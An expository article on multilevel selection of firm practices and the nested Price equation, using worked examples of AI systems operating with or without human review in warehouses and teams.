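# Multilevel selection of practices within and between firms

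## What it means for a working practice to be selected

Multilevel selection of practices is a way of explaining why some ways of working become common while others die out. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where a trait can spread because its carriers multiply faster than others, and small carriers sit inside large ones, as cells do in organisms. In the economic version, the trait is a practice, meaning a way of working that a group keeps repeating over time. The carriers are teams, plants and divisions, and the firms they belong to. A practice can become more common because the firms that use it outgrow their rivals. It can also spread within a single firm, when managers give more money and staff to the plants that use it or when other plants adopt it.

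Much of the economic work on the subject goes back to Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which called practices "routines" and compared them to genes. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson's *The Concept of a Routine* (2004) criticizes them for using the word sometimes for what people in a firm do and sometimes for what they are able and disposed to do. Hodgson argues for the second meaning, because a firm still has its routines after it closes for the day, when nobody is carrying them out. He also uses "habit" only for individuals and "routine" only for groups, since a routine depends on several people whose habits trigger one another.

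A practice is also different from a written rule. Nelson and Winter describe an office where the official day runs from nine to five but little gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. The shorter day is the routine. Similarly, if a manual requires a clerk to approve every order and the clerk approves them all without reading them, the practice is to let every order through.

### Why practices last

Any selection among firms requires traits that stay stable for some time, as Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen (2006) argue in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*. If every plant changed its methods at random each week, one plant's faster growth would have no lasting effect on which methods were used.

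One of several reasons Nelson and Winter give for expecting stability is that organisations remember mostly by doing. They argue that written records hold only part of the knowledge that keeps a plant running. The rest is in its members' heads and in the signals that pass between them, such as the hand signal that a crane operator reads as "down a little more". Skills that people use only briefly every year or two deteriorate. Using a practice therefore helps preserve it, and an abandoned practice may be hard to recover. For example, if nobody has checked an order for three years, there may be nobody left who would recognise a bad one.

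Routines also persist for political reasons. Bosses and workers, and rival executives, have settled into what Nelson and Winter call a truce, in which people do the usual amount of work, complain the usual amount and don't demand new terms. A sensible change can fail because somebody reads it as an attack on the truce. Ordinary management adds to the inertia. When an employee with unique knowledge leaves, the successor does the job a little differently, and the routine "mutates". Supervisors and veterans resist such changes, even some that would have been improvements, because nobody understands the whole system well enough to know what else will break.

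Copying a practice to a new place is harder than keeping it going. Nelson and Winter repeat Michael Polanyi's story of a machine for blowing light bulbs that worked in Germany, while an identical machine in Hungary failed for a year to make one flawless bulb. A firm that already runs a routine can use its existing plant as a template and send a few people who know the work, which outsiders usually cannot do. This gives such firms an edge over imitators, which is partly why the growth of existing users deserves separate attention.

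Nelson and Winter say the argument fits organisations that provide visibly the same goods or services for long periods, but fits research laboratories and consulting firms poorly. It applies more easily to a warehouse than to a software group that reorganises its work every quarter, because far fewer of the software group's practices last long enough to be selected.

### Teams, plants, firms and industries

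A team belongs to a plant or division, the plant to a firm, and the firm to an industry. At every level, the members need something scarce. J.W. Stoelhorst (2008) bases his account of selection on this scarcity in *Universal Darwinism from the bottom up*. In his account, a system lasts only while it secures enough resources from its surroundings, and selection pressure exists to the degree that those resources are scarce.

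Teams compete for staff and budget. Plants and divisions compete for investment and volume, for instance when a retailer decides which warehouse will serve a new region. Firms compete for customers, whose money pays suppliers, employees and owners. Industries also grow or shrink relative to each other as spending moves between them.

Within a firm, the level that matters for selection is the unit, which is a plant, division or team that receives its own share of the firm's resources. If a night shift's headcount always rises and falls with the day shift's, the night shift cannot grow at the day shift's expense, so it is not a unit in this sense, no matter how differently its members work.

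Evolutionary economists have mostly studied the firm as a whole. Stoelhorst points out that Nelson and Winter describe the inside of the firm in realistic detail but reduce all of it to routines in their models of economic growth. He treats the firm as a selection environment of its own, where people compete for money and status under pressure from prices, peers, superiors and experts. His subject is individual behaviour, but a warehouse manager faces much the same pressures. Head office may cut the budget or issue an order, other managers may have changed their methods, and an auditor may have written a rule. The budget cut works by selection, because it shrinks the warehouse, while the other pressures work by conversion, because they get the manager to do things differently.

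### Three ways for the same practice to spread

Suppose a retailer has two warehouses, North and South, each handling 100 truckloads a week. Software decides what both warehouses reorder from suppliers. At South a clerk approves each order before it goes out, while at North the orders go straight to the supplier. A rival retailer has two warehouses of the same size, and clerks approve the orders at both. Unchecked ordering therefore covers 100 of the 400 weekly truckloads. The table uses invented figures to show three separate things that could happen next.

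| Event | North | South | Rival's two warehouses | Share of truckloads under unchecked ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100, unchecked | 100, checked | 200, checked | 25% |
| The first retailer doubles in size, both warehouses alike | 200, unchecked | 200, checked | 200, checked | 33% |
| Its managers move 50 truckloads from South to North | 150, unchecked | 50, checked | 200, checked | 37.5% |
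| South drops its checks | 100, unchecked | 100, unchecked | 200, checked | 50% |

When the first retailer doubles, no warehouse changes how it works, and the mix inside each firm stays the same. The practice spreads because the firm that has more of it grew. This is selection between firms, which also covers firms entering and leaving the market. When managers move truckloads from South to North, both firms stay the same size and every warehouse keeps its method, so the change is selection within firms. When South drops its checks, no truckloads move, and the change is conversion, in which a unit changes its own practice through learning, imitation or an order from above. Real industries mix all three, and the Price equation, an identity named after the population geneticist George Price, separates them.

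Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish selection from conversion in general terms. Selection changes the make-up of a population while its members keep their properties, whereas transmission and innovation change the members while the population stays the same. After selection between firms, those without the selected practice are smaller or gone, but after conversion they still exist, with the same owners and customers, and have adopted the practice.

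The table doesn't show why anything grew. North may have gained volume because unchecked orders are cheaper, or because it is next to a motorway. In Hodgson and Knudsen's example, a wolverine that catches slow reindeer and an avalanche that buries reindeer at random both leave fewer reindeer, but only the wolverine selects for speed. Biologists call unequal survival alone "sorting", and on this strict usage "selection" is always a claim about causes. Price's own definition, which the same paper adopts, is looser and requires only that growth be non-randomly related to the trait. "Selection between firms" and "selection within firms" follow this looser usage and refer to changes in an average, so whether the practice caused the growth has to be shown separately.

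### What people copy and what prospers

In biology, genes make copies of themselves, while the animal eats, flees and breeds. The philosopher of biology David Hull called the thing that passes on its structure a replicator. He called the cohesive whole that deals with the environment, and whose success determines how many copies follow, an interactor. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) applies these terms to the economy, with the routine as the replicator and the firm as the interactor.

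They count copying as replication only if the original helps to cause the copy, the copy resembles the original, the information behind the resemblance comes from the original, and there are two where there was one. If staff from North train the staff of a new warehouse, North's way of ordering has replicated, but it has not if another warehouse develops the same method independently.

The test for an interactor is stricter. Let *w* be the candidate and ε a small positive number. If *w* perishes, its routines must perish too with probability at least 1 − ε, and they must interact with the outside world through *w*. Any replicator or interactor outside *w* must be nearly independent of it, so that the end of either causes the end of the other with probability below ε. The properties of *w* must also determine the expected number of successors to its routines. Hodgson and Knudsen find that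 firms meet these conditions. Teams generally fail the independence condition, because a team seldom survives its firm's bankruptcy.

That verdict seems hard to reconcile with selection within firms. It rests partly on evidence from mergers, where Hodgson and Knudsen report that acquired teams and routines seldom survive intact. Nelson and Winter are less sure that the firm is the right carrier. In a footnote, they suggest that the memory of a company with many scattered sites may exist mainly in the sites, and they ask how much would change at a plant that passed, as a working whole, from one very large corporation to another. They leave the question open, and the merger evidence does not settle it. Hodgson and Knudsen also note that acquisitions tend to go better when the buyer breaks up the acquired firm's culture, so some routines may vanish because the new owner removes them rather than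 because they could not survive outside the old firm.

Selection within firms needs units that differ in a practice and can grow or shrink while the firm stands, but those units don't have to be able to survive alone. Hodgson and Knudsen themselves accept that managers select among routines inside the firm. Their test does show that units depend on the firm. North can take volume from South for years, but if the retailer fails, North probably closes with it.

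The same paper treats imitation by other firms as one way a successful firm's routines multiply. That is selection if we count copies of a routine, but if we count warehouses and firms, a rival that imitates North has converted to North's routine. Only the second method separates growth from imitation.

### Selection with and without a selector

Managers choose to move volume to North. One retailer can double in size while another doesn't grow without anyone choosing that outcome, because thousands of customers each decide where to shop. It may seem odd to call both of these "selection".

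The economist John Commons thought artificial and natural selection were opposed, and that selection without a selector left no room for human will. Hodgson and Knudsen answer that Darwin used the work of animal breeders to illustrate natural selection, and that market selection also involves choice, since managers' decisions help to bankrupt firms even when nobody intends the overall result. Stoelhorst emphasizes how well each competitor secures scarce resources, and treats whether anyone chooses among them as secondary. Both kinds count as selection because they change the mix of practices by changing the resources available to each practice's carriers.

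Selection within firms and selection between firms differ in what success depends on. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Hodgson and Knudsen call managers' choice among routines "vicarious selection", because it relies on perceptions of what works and substitutes for testing by the outside environment. A manager who sees costs per truckload and the reports that reach head office may miss the empty shelves that customers see. Neither kind of selection guarantees improvement. On the 2006 paper's account, selection would still occur if a dictator eliminated the most efficient firms.

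A deliberate choice also doesn't show that selection has taken place. A memo telling South to stop checking orders is as deliberate as a budget decision, but it moves no resources, so its effect is conversion. If every warehouse gets the memo and obeys it, the warehouses no longer differ in whether they check orders, so selection within that firm can't act on the practice.

### Autonomous AI operation as a practice

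If the ordering software is an AI system, North's way of ordering is a simple case of autonomous AI operation, which is work that AI systems carry out without a person approving each consequential step. Human oversight means that people review, approve or intervene in such work. South may run the same software as North, so the presence of AI does not distinguish the two.

The practice comes in degrees. One could score a warehouse by the share of its orders that go out without a person's approval. South would then score 0 and North 1, and a warehouse where clerks look only at large orders would fall in between. The first retailer, with half its volume in each warehouse, scores 0.5 and its rival 0. With these scores, one can ask how much of a change in the industry's average came by each route.

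Software is easy to copy, but Nelson and Winter's account suggests that it is harder to copy the arrangements around it, such as who deals with a wrong delivery, who answers for a bad order, and what clerks do once their approval is no longer needed. Dropping the check at an old site may also break a truce, while a new site can start with no truce to break. Conversion could therefore be slow even where the technology is cheap, but this would need to be measured.

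Organisation scholars have long disputed how much each route contributes. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman stressed the selection of whole firms and the limits on what any one firm can change about itself, while others put more weight on adaptation. Hodgson, in *Understanding Organizational Evolution*, calls the matter largely empirical. One question about autonomous AI operation is whether it will spread mainly because the firms that use it outgrow others, because it attracts resources inside firms, or because existing units switch to it. Another is whether selection within firms favours the same practices as selection between them. North may win volume from South year after year because its costs look lower with nobody paid to check, while the retailer that owns them both loses customers over the bad orders that nobody caught.

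## The Price equation for units nested in firms

The Price equation splits the change in a population's average into a part due to members growing at different rates and a part due to change inside the members. George Price, who published it in 1970, was new to biology. He had worked on the Manhattan Project, in science journalism and at IBM (Gardner, 2020, *Price's equation made clear*). He quit IBM at 44, according to *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics* (Frank, 1995), and moved to the Galton Laboratories in London in 1967.

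The original paper, *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970), is mostly about gene frequencies but also applies the mathematics to students. If students with higher IQs are more likely to finish a course, those who finish will have a higher average IQ than those who started, even if nobody's IQ has changed. A fuller version of the equation allows for IQs that change during the course. Analyzing an industry requires this version because firms grow at different rates and also change how they work.

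### An example with two firms

Suppose firms A and B each start the year with a budget of $100 million. In both firms, some teams run AI systems autonomously and others keep human review. The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, show how the budgets change over the year, assuming for now that no team changes its method.

| Work | Start | End | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reviewed | 80 | 88 | 1.10 |
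| A, autonomous | 20 | 32 | 1.60 |
| B, reviewed | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| B, autonomous | 80 | 76 | 0.95 |
| Both firms together | 200 | 210 | 1.05 |

Autonomous operation accounts for 100 of the 200 million at the start and 108 of the 210 million at the end. Its share rises only from 0.500 to 0.514, even though the autonomous teams did much better than the reviewing teams in both firms, growing faster in A and shrinking less in B. The rise is small because A, the firm that grew, started with less autonomous operation than B.

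The derivation needs four quantities for each firm. The letter *j* stands for any one firm, and capital letters stand for the whole industry.

| Symbol | Meaning | A | B | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sⱼ | Firm *j*'s share of the industry's resources at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| wⱼ | Growth factor: firm *j*'s resources at the end divided by those at the start | 1.2 | 0.9 | W = 1.05 |
| zⱼ | Share of firm *j*'s resources under autonomous operation at the start | 0.2 | 0.8 | Z = 0.5 |
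| Δzⱼ | Change in zⱼ over the period | +0.067 | +0.044 | ΔZ = +0.014 |

Both industry averages are weighted by size, so a firm that starts with twice the resources counts twice as much. In symbols, Z = Σ sⱼzⱼ and W = Σ sⱼwⱼ, where Σ is the sum over all firms. A prime (′) marks a value at the end of the period.

### Deriving the equation

By the end of the year, firm *j* has wⱼ times its old resources and the industry has W times its own. The firm's new share of the industry is therefore s′ⱼ = sⱼwⱼ/W. For A this is 0.5 × 1.2/1.05, or 0.571. The share of autonomous operation inside the firm is now zⱼ + Δzⱼ. Subtracting the old industry average from the new one gives

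ΔZ = Σ sⱼ(wⱼ/W)(zⱼ + Δzⱼ) − Z

Multiplying through by W and separating zⱼ from Δzⱼ gives

W·ΔZ = (Σ sⱼwⱼzⱼ − W·Z) + Σ sⱼwⱼΔzⱼ

The part in brackets is the size-weighted covariance of growth and practice. Statisticians usually write it as Σ sⱼ(wⱼ − W)(zⱼ − Z), which comes to the same thing when multiplied out. It is positive if firms with more of the practice than average also tend to grow faster than average, and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. The last sum is the size-weighted average of wⱼΔzⱼ. With E as the symbol for such an average, the result is the Price equation:

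W·ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

For A and B, the covariance is −0.045 and the average is +0.060. Dividing each by W, which is 1.05, gives contributions of −0.043 and +0.057 to the industry's change. These add up to the observed rise of 0.014.

Price also wrote the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope comes from fitting a straight line to growth against the practice. Here it is −0.5, so a firm with ten percentage points more autonomous operation has a growth factor 0.05 lower. The variance, 0.09, measures how much the firms differ. If every firm had the same share of autonomous operation, the variance would be zero and unequal growth among firms could not change the average. Gardner argues that the product of slope and variance is exact however badly the line fits the individual members, in answer to some critics who took the straight line to mean that the equation works only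 for linear relationships.

### The same equation inside each firm

The −0.043 term is selection between firms. The +0.057 term covers everything that changed the mix inside A and B, which at this stage could be either selection within firms or conversion. Someone with only the firms' totals could not tell whether A had moved money to its autonomous teams or had told some reviewing teams to stop reviewing.

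The way to separate them is to notice that W·ΔZ and wⱼ·Δzⱼ have the same form. Each is a growth factor multiplied by the change in an average, for the industry in one case and for a single firm in the other. A firm is also a population, made up of its units, so the Price equation holds inside it:

wⱼ·Δzⱼ = Covⱼ(w, z) + Eⱼ(w·Δz)

The subscript on Cov and E means that they run over the units of firm *j*, each weighted by its share of that firm's resources. Writing wᵢⱼ and zᵢⱼ for unit *i* of firm *j*, and substituting this line into the equation for the industry, gives the nested form:

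W·ΔZ = Cov(wⱼ, zⱼ) + E(Covⱼ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)) + E(Eⱼ(wᵢⱼ·Δzᵢⱼ))

From left to right, the terms on the right-hand side are selection between firms, selection within firms and conversion.

In A, the autonomous teams have a growth factor of 1.6 and the reviewing teams 1.1, compared with 1.2 for the firm as a whole. A's covariance is therefore 0.2 × (1.6 − 1.2) × (1 − 0.2) + 0.8 × (1.1 − 1.2) × (0 − 0.2) = 0.080. The same calculation for B gives 0.040. The average of the two is 0.060, and dividing by 1.05 gives 0.057. Since no team changed its method, all of the +0.057 is due to selection within firms.

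Now suppose ten equal teams do A's reviewed work, each with a budget of $8 million at the start of the year and $8.8 million at the end. During the year one team stops reviewing, and no budgets change as a result. Another $8.8 million of the $210 million is under autonomous operation at the end, which adds 0.042 to the industry's average.

| Route | Change in the autonomous share |
|---|---|
| Selection between firms | −0.043 |
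| Selection within firms | +0.057 |
| Conversion | +0.042 |
| Total (from 0.500 to 0.556) | +0.056 |

The equation counts the converted team at its final size, but economists often use another convention. *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth* (Holm, 2014) compares the Price equation with the most common method for splitting up productivity growth, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 1998. Their method counts the change at the starting size and puts the rest in a separate "cross" term. Here that would split the 0.042 into 0.040 for the change itself and 0.002 for the growth that went with it. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) describes another version, which moves the cross term into selection. The choice hardly matters in this example, but it would if the converted teams had doubled in size.

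The same substitution can be made for each division, since a division contains teams and its change may come from money moving among them. Andersen, in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis* (2004), recommends continuing until the units have no meaningful selection inside them. In practice, the data usually stop at a higher level, and any selection below that level then counts as conversion. A study with figures for divisions but not for teams could therefore report a lot of conversion in a firm where no team had changed its practices.

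### From groups of animals to corporations

Others had found parts of this equation before Price. Robertson reached the covariance formula in 1966, and Li found it independently in 1967. Robertson's work was on dairy farming, according to LaGatta's *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022). Frank credits Price with the more general equation, which is exact because it includes the remaining term. The 1970 paper did not deal with groups. Price wrote that group selection would need more complex mathematics and promised further papers.

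At the time, many biologists thought group selection was a mistake, including W.D. Hamilton, who was known for explaining how altruism can evolve among relatives. In a passage that ProSocial World (2022) reprints, Hamilton recalls Price asking, "Have you seen how my formula works for group selection?" Hamilton had not. He had thought the idea of group selection was too vague, and its effect too weak against selection among individuals, to be of much use. Price published the nested form in 1972, and Hamilton developed it in a 1975 chapter, "Innate Social Aptitudes of Man". Frank traces essentially all modern discussion of multilevel selection to those two works.

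Price's 1972 derivation started with groups and worked down to their members, as the steps above go from firms to teams. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* (2020), points out that this order is useful because it can show that differences between a group and its descendants, which look like imperfect inheritance, come from selection among the group's members. Similarly, firm A seems to have changed its practices over the year, but before the one team converts, some of its teams have only grown more than others.

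Biologists wanted the nested form mainly to study altruism. Within any mixed group, altruists become less common because others take the benefits and give nothing back. Altruism can still spread if groups with more altruists grow fast enough to make up for this loss. Andersen writes this condition as the covariance between groups exceeding the average loss within them. In the example, human review follows the same pattern, with its share falling within both firms but rising through selection between them, because A had more of it and grew. The loss is larger, so review declines overall even before any team converts. The figures don't show that review made A grow, so the resemblance to altruism is only arithmetical.

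Economists came close to the equation well before they used it by name. Andersen quotes a footnote in Nelson and Winter's 1982 book that adapts a theorem by the geneticist R.A. Fisher to their model of an industry. In the model, average costs fall faster when costs differ more among firms. Andersen shows that this follows from the Price equation when firms grow at different rates but don't otherwise change. Stan Metcalfe remarked in 2002 that evolutionary economists had been using the equation for years without knowing it.

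Andersen also describes how an economist can first calculate the selection among corporations, then apply the equation again to the remaining change. The second step shows that this change includes selection between the plants of each corporation.

Holm warns that when resources move from one plant to another, the cause may be competition or a manager's decision. If both plants belong to the same firm, the nested form counts the movement as selection within firms. If they belong to different firms, the movement can also affect the between-firm term. Researchers studying plants can separate these cases only if they know who owns each plant. Holm applies the nested form one level up, to Danish firms within industries.

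### Firms and units that open or close

So far, A and B and their teams have existed all year. A firm that closes is easy to include, because its growth factor is zero. A new firm is harder to include, because it had no resources at the start from which to calculate a growth factor, and no starting practice to compare with its later one. Biologists have the same difficulty with immigrants. Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that adds a term for newcomers without ancestors in the population.

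Holm derives entry and exit terms for firms in an economy and for firms within industries. Replacing industries with firms, and firms with units, gives the terms below. Here sᵢⱼ is a unit's share of its own firm's resources, and Δs is the change in a share. The outer sums for units run over firms that last the whole period. The terms add up to ΔZ, so they don't need to be divided by W.

| Route | Event | Term |
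|---|---|---|
| Selection between firms | Continuing firms gain or lose share | Σ Δsⱼ(zⱼ − Z) |
| | Firms enter | + Σ s′ⱼ(z′ⱼ − Z) |
| | Firms exit | − Σ sⱼ(zⱼ − Z) |
| Selection within firms | Continuing units gain or lose share | + Σ s′ⱼ Σ Δsᵢⱼ(zᵢⱼ − zⱼ) |
| | Units open | + Σ s′ⱼ Σ s′ᵢⱼ(z′ᵢⱼ − zⱼ) |
| | Units close | − Σ s′ⱼ Σ sᵢⱼ(zᵢⱼ − zⱼ) |
| Conversion | Continuing units change their practice | + Σ s′ⱼ Σ s′ᵢⱼΔzᵢⱼ |

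An entering firm raises the average if it has more of the practice than the industry had at the start, and an exiting firm raises it if it had less. Suppose a third firm, C, opens during the year and ends it with a budget of $40 million, all for autonomous work. A and B do exactly what they did before, including the one conversion. C's entry adds 0.080 to the average and the continuing firms now contribute −0.036, so selection between firms totals +0.044, compared with −0.043 without C. Selection within firms falls from 0.057 to 0.048 and conversion from 0.042 to 0.035, because A and B now make up less of the industry. A study that leaves out young firms could easily get the direction of selection between firms wrong, as it would here if it left out C.

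Each unit is compared with the firm it belongs to. Suppose A opens a team that does 40% of its work without review, when A's starting average is 20% and the industry's is 50%. In the nested form, the opening counts in favour of autonomous operation because it moves A in that direction, and any effect of A's own growth goes into the between-firm term. If we ignored firms and compared the team with the industry, the opening would count against autonomous operation. Holm makes the same argument about firms that enter an industry with low productivity. Baldwin and Gu, whom Holm cites, prefer to compare entrants with the firms that leave, which would give different entry and exit terms.

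The split between conversion and selection also depends on what counts as the same unit. Suppose that, instead of converting its $8 million reviewing team, A closes it and opens an autonomous team that ends the year with the same $8.8 million. The industry ends up as before, with an autonomous share of 0.556, but conversion falls from 0.042 to zero and selection within firms rises from 0.057 to 0.099. In a real firm, the difference may depend only on how the change is recorded. If a team gets a new manager, half its staff leave and its work no longer goes through review, one company may record a reorganisation and another a closure. A size cutoff in the data can also make an existing firm look like a new one. Holm leaves out firms with fewer than the equivalent of eight full-time employees, so a firm "enters" when it reaches that size, even if it is twenty years old.

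### Limits of the equation

The Price equation holds for any set of figures, however they are grouped. Andersen notes that one could group firms by the first letter of their names and still get a term for selection between groups. Lehtonen makes a similar point about animals that don't live in groups. A researcher can assign them to groups arbitrarily, and the between-group term may well be nonzero.

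The same problem arises with the boundaries of firms, though firms are less arbitrary than letters of the alphabet. Suppose that, before any conversion, one holding company owns both A and B. If we count it as a single firm, there is no selection between firms, and selection within firms is +0.014. If we count A and B separately, selection is −0.043 between firms and +0.057 within them. Both sets of figures are correct. Which is more useful depends on who decides how much money A and B get. If head office divides a common budget between them, treating them as one firm makes sense.

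Some critics think an equation that cannot fail has little value. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Gardner replies that this is just what a child learning football needs to know, and that the equation is useful as a general definition of selection. Frank had himself called the equation a mathematical tautology, meaning that it writes the same quantity in another form. He says the value of doing so depends on what the new form makes easier to see. For A and B, it shows that the average barely changed because two large movements in opposite directions nearly cancelled. But the terms would have added up whatever had happened, so their adding up is no evidence for any explanation of the movements.

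Growth through luck also counts as selection, for instance if A's autonomous teams got more money because their managers happened to present their budgets on a good day. Biologists sometimes deal with this by replacing actual growth with expected growth, averaged over the ways things might have gone, as Gardner explains. For a firm, that requires a model of how it sets budgets, which the accounts alone don't provide.

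The equation also compares only two dates and leaves out what happens between them. Suppose a reviewing team switches to autonomous operation in January and then doubles in size by December. If we use figures only from the start and end of the year, the team's growth counts in favour of review, and its whole doubled budget counts as conversion. If we also use figures from February, nearly all the growth counts in favour of autonomous operation. Holm shows that the selection terms for two short periods don't generally add up to the selection term for the whole period. Over a long interval, firms' initial practices become a poor guide to their practices when they grew. Firms that start and fail within the interval aren't counted at all. The studies Holm reviews use intervals from one year to 42 years, which makes their results hard to compare.

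One also cannot simply run the equation forward because, as Frank explains, it gives the average for the next period but not the covariances needed to apply it again. Andersen adds that the conditions for success change over time. Firms that expand quickly do best while a market has plenty of room, but those finely adapted to the market do best once it is crowded.

If every team keeps the same growth factor, the autonomous share in the original example, without the conversion or firm C, would rise from 0.514 to 0.537 in the second year. This increase of 0.022 is larger than the first year's 0.014, partly because A's fast-growing autonomous teams are now a bigger part of A, so A grows by 23% instead of 20%. But this forecast depends on the assumption that growth factors stay the same, and they might not. A's head office might stop increasing the autonomous teams' budgets once the easy work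 runs out, or customers may have chosen A because most of its work was still under review. To predict what will happen next, we would need to know why the teams received more money and why A grew while B shrank.

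## Telling a unit's own advantage from its effect on the whole firm

The main objection to the nested equation is that it can show selection between firms even when no unit's growth depended on which firm it belonged to. Suppose autonomous units grow by 30% a year and reviewed units stay the same size, whoever owns them. Two firms start the year equal in size, one with 20% of its resources in autonomous units and the other with 80%. The first grows by 6% and the second by 24%. The nested equation gives +0.048 for selection within firms and +0.027 for selection between them. (These figures, like those below, are contributions to W·ΔZ, before dividing by the industry's growth factor.) If the firms had exchanged units at random before the year began, every unit would still have grown by the same amount, but most of the between-firm term would probably have disappeared.

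The difference would matter to a buyer. A rival that bought one of these autonomous units would also get its growth if that growth came from the unit's own advantage, but might get none if it came from something about the unit's old firm.

Biologists had noticed the problem before Price published his equation. In 1966 George Williams contrasted a "herd of fleet deer" with a "fleet herd of deer". A herd may lose few members to predators simply because each deer in it runs fast. The philosopher Elliott Sober later described organisms whose success depends only on their own height. Groups of tall organisms do better than groups of short ones, but no organism gains from having tall neighbours. Okasha (2004) argues in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis* that most people would see no group selection in Sober's example, so the between-group term cannot measure group selection.

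One way to avoid this problem is to change what counts as a group. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson count organisms as a group only if they affect each other's success through the trait in question. By that definition, the two firms above are not groups. Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, point out the awkward consequence that a tiny interaction can produce a great deal of group selection where there was none. If each firm's autonomous work slowed its units' growth by even a thousandth, the firms would become groups and the between-firm term would jump from zero to almost 0.027.

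### Contextual analysis

The usual alternative is contextual analysis, which Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth brought into biology from the social sciences in 1987. It gives every unit two traits, its own practice and its firm's average practice, and fits a regression:

growth factor = constant + β₁ × (unit's practice) + β₂ × (firm's average practice) + residual

The coefficient β₁ measures how growth differs between units with different practices in firms with the same average, and β₂ measures how it differs between units with the same practice in firms with different averages. In the example above, β₁ is 0.3 and β₂ is zero, because once we know whether a unit is autonomous, knowing its firm doesn't improve the prediction of its growth. Regressing growth on the firm's average alone would give a coefficient of 0.3, which is why Okasha insists on controlling for the unit's own practice.

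With these coefficients, the change due to selection is β₁ times the variance among all units plus β₂ times the variance among firms' averages. This gives 0.075 for the units' own practices and 0 for the firms, compared with 0.048 and 0.027 in the nested equation. Frank doesn't see the methods as rivals, since contextual analysis starts from Price's covariance and adds a specific model of what growth depends on.

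When the firm's trait is the average of its units, both methods use the same two slopes. The slope of growth on practice is β₁ among units of the same firm and β₁ + β₂ among firms. The nested equation attributes all of the second slope to selection between firms, while contextual analysis first subtracts β₁, the part that the units' own practices would produce in any firm.

Field biologists use the method for this reason. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of water striders, regresses each male's reproductive success on his own aggression and on the average aggression in his pool. The researchers avoided the Price equation because it might lead them to mistake a by-product of individual selection for group selection. The group's trait can also be something other than an average. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour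 in the wild* uses 19 years of data and includes measures of each group's whole social network. A study of firms could similarly include a variable for whether a central team deals with AI system failures.

### A model with a cost to the firm

The effect on the firm is zero in the opening example, but it may not be in practice. Let *a* be 1 for an autonomous unit and 0 for a reviewed one, and let *A* be the autonomous share of its firm's resources. (*A* is no longer the name of a firm, as it was in the earlier example.) The growth factor of a unit is

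w = 1 + b·a − h·A

Here b is the unit's advantage in the contest for resources, and h is the harm to its firm, spread over all the firm's units. In regression terms, β₁ is b and β₂ is −h.

In a firm with ten equal units, where b = 0.3 and h = 0.5, one unit becoming autonomous raises *A* by 0.1, which lowers the growth factor of each of the ten units by 0.05. The autonomous unit still gains 0.25 overall, but the other nine lose 0.45 in total, so the firm as a whole loses.

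To find out whether autonomy spreads, we need the covariance between growth and practice over all units in the industry. From the formula for w, this is

Cov(w, a) = b·Var(a) − h·Cov(A, a)

Within any firm, the units' departures from the firm's average cancel out, so Cov(A, a) is just Var(A), the variance among firms' averages. The between-firm share of variance, F, is Var(A) divided by Var(a). If no unit changes its practice, the Price equation therefore becomes

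W·ΔZ = Var(a)·(b − h·F)

If units differ at all, the variance is positive, so autonomy spreads when **b > h·F**. The cost matters less when F is small because it then falls almost equally on autonomous and reviewed units. When F is large, autonomous units mostly have autonomous neighbours and bear most of the cost themselves.

For the same two firms as before, at 0.2 and 0.8, the variance is 0.25 among all units and 0.09 between firms, so F is 0.36. The growth factors below use b = 0.3 and h = 0.5.

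| | Firm at 20% | Firm at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous units | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Reviewed units | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Whole firm | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Autonomous units do better than reviewed units in both firms, but the firm with more autonomy shrinks faster. A firm's average growth factor is 1 + (b − h)·A, so the between-firm term is (b − h)·Var(A), or −0.2 × 0.09 = −0.018. The within-firm term is b times the remaining variance, or 0.3 × 0.16 = +0.048. Dividing their sum, +0.030, by W = 0.9 gives an increase of about 0.033. The autonomous share of the industry therefore rises from 50% to 53.3%, even though the spread of autonomy makes the industry smaller.

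If b is only 0.15, it is below h·F (0.18). The within-firm term drops to +0.024 and the between-firm term to −0.0315. Autonomy's share of the industry then falls from 50% to 49.1%, even though autonomous units still outgrow their neighbours in both firms.

Some theorists find it odd that this model treats a unit as part of its own surroundings by including it in the firm's average. The "neighbour approach" replaces the firm's average with the average of the other units. In the ten-unit firm, it gives 0.25 for the unit's own practice and −0.45 for its neighbours', instead of 0.3 and −0.5. The difference matters in a firm with two divisions but hardly at all in one with a hundred teams.

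### When firms and units pull in different directions

The sign of b gives the direction of selection within firms, and the sign of b − h gives the direction between them. A negative h means that autonomous operation benefits the firm rather than harming it.

| b | b − h | Within firms | Between firms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Autonomy gains | Autonomy gains | Spreads |
| + | − | Autonomy gains | Autonomy loses | Spreads only if b > h·F |
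| − | + | Autonomy loses | Autonomy gains | Spreads only if b > h·F |
| − | − | Autonomy loses | Autonomy loses | Declines |

The second row is the case worked out above, where units win resources with a practice that harms their firm. Water striders may be an example from nature. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (Thies and Watson, 2021) describes research in which aggressive males mate more often than others in the same patch of water, but females leave the patches where males are most aggressive.

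In the third row, a firm's internal rules discourage a practice that the market rewards. Suppose head office charges every autonomous unit for the risk it creates, while customers prefer firms with more autonomous operation because they deliver faster. With b = −0.1, h = −0.4 and the two firms at 0.2 and 0.8, the within-firm term is −0.016 and the between-firm term is +0.027, so autonomy spreads. If the firms were closer together, at 0.3 and 0.7, F would be only 0.16 and autonomy would decline, even with the same customer preferences and internal charge.

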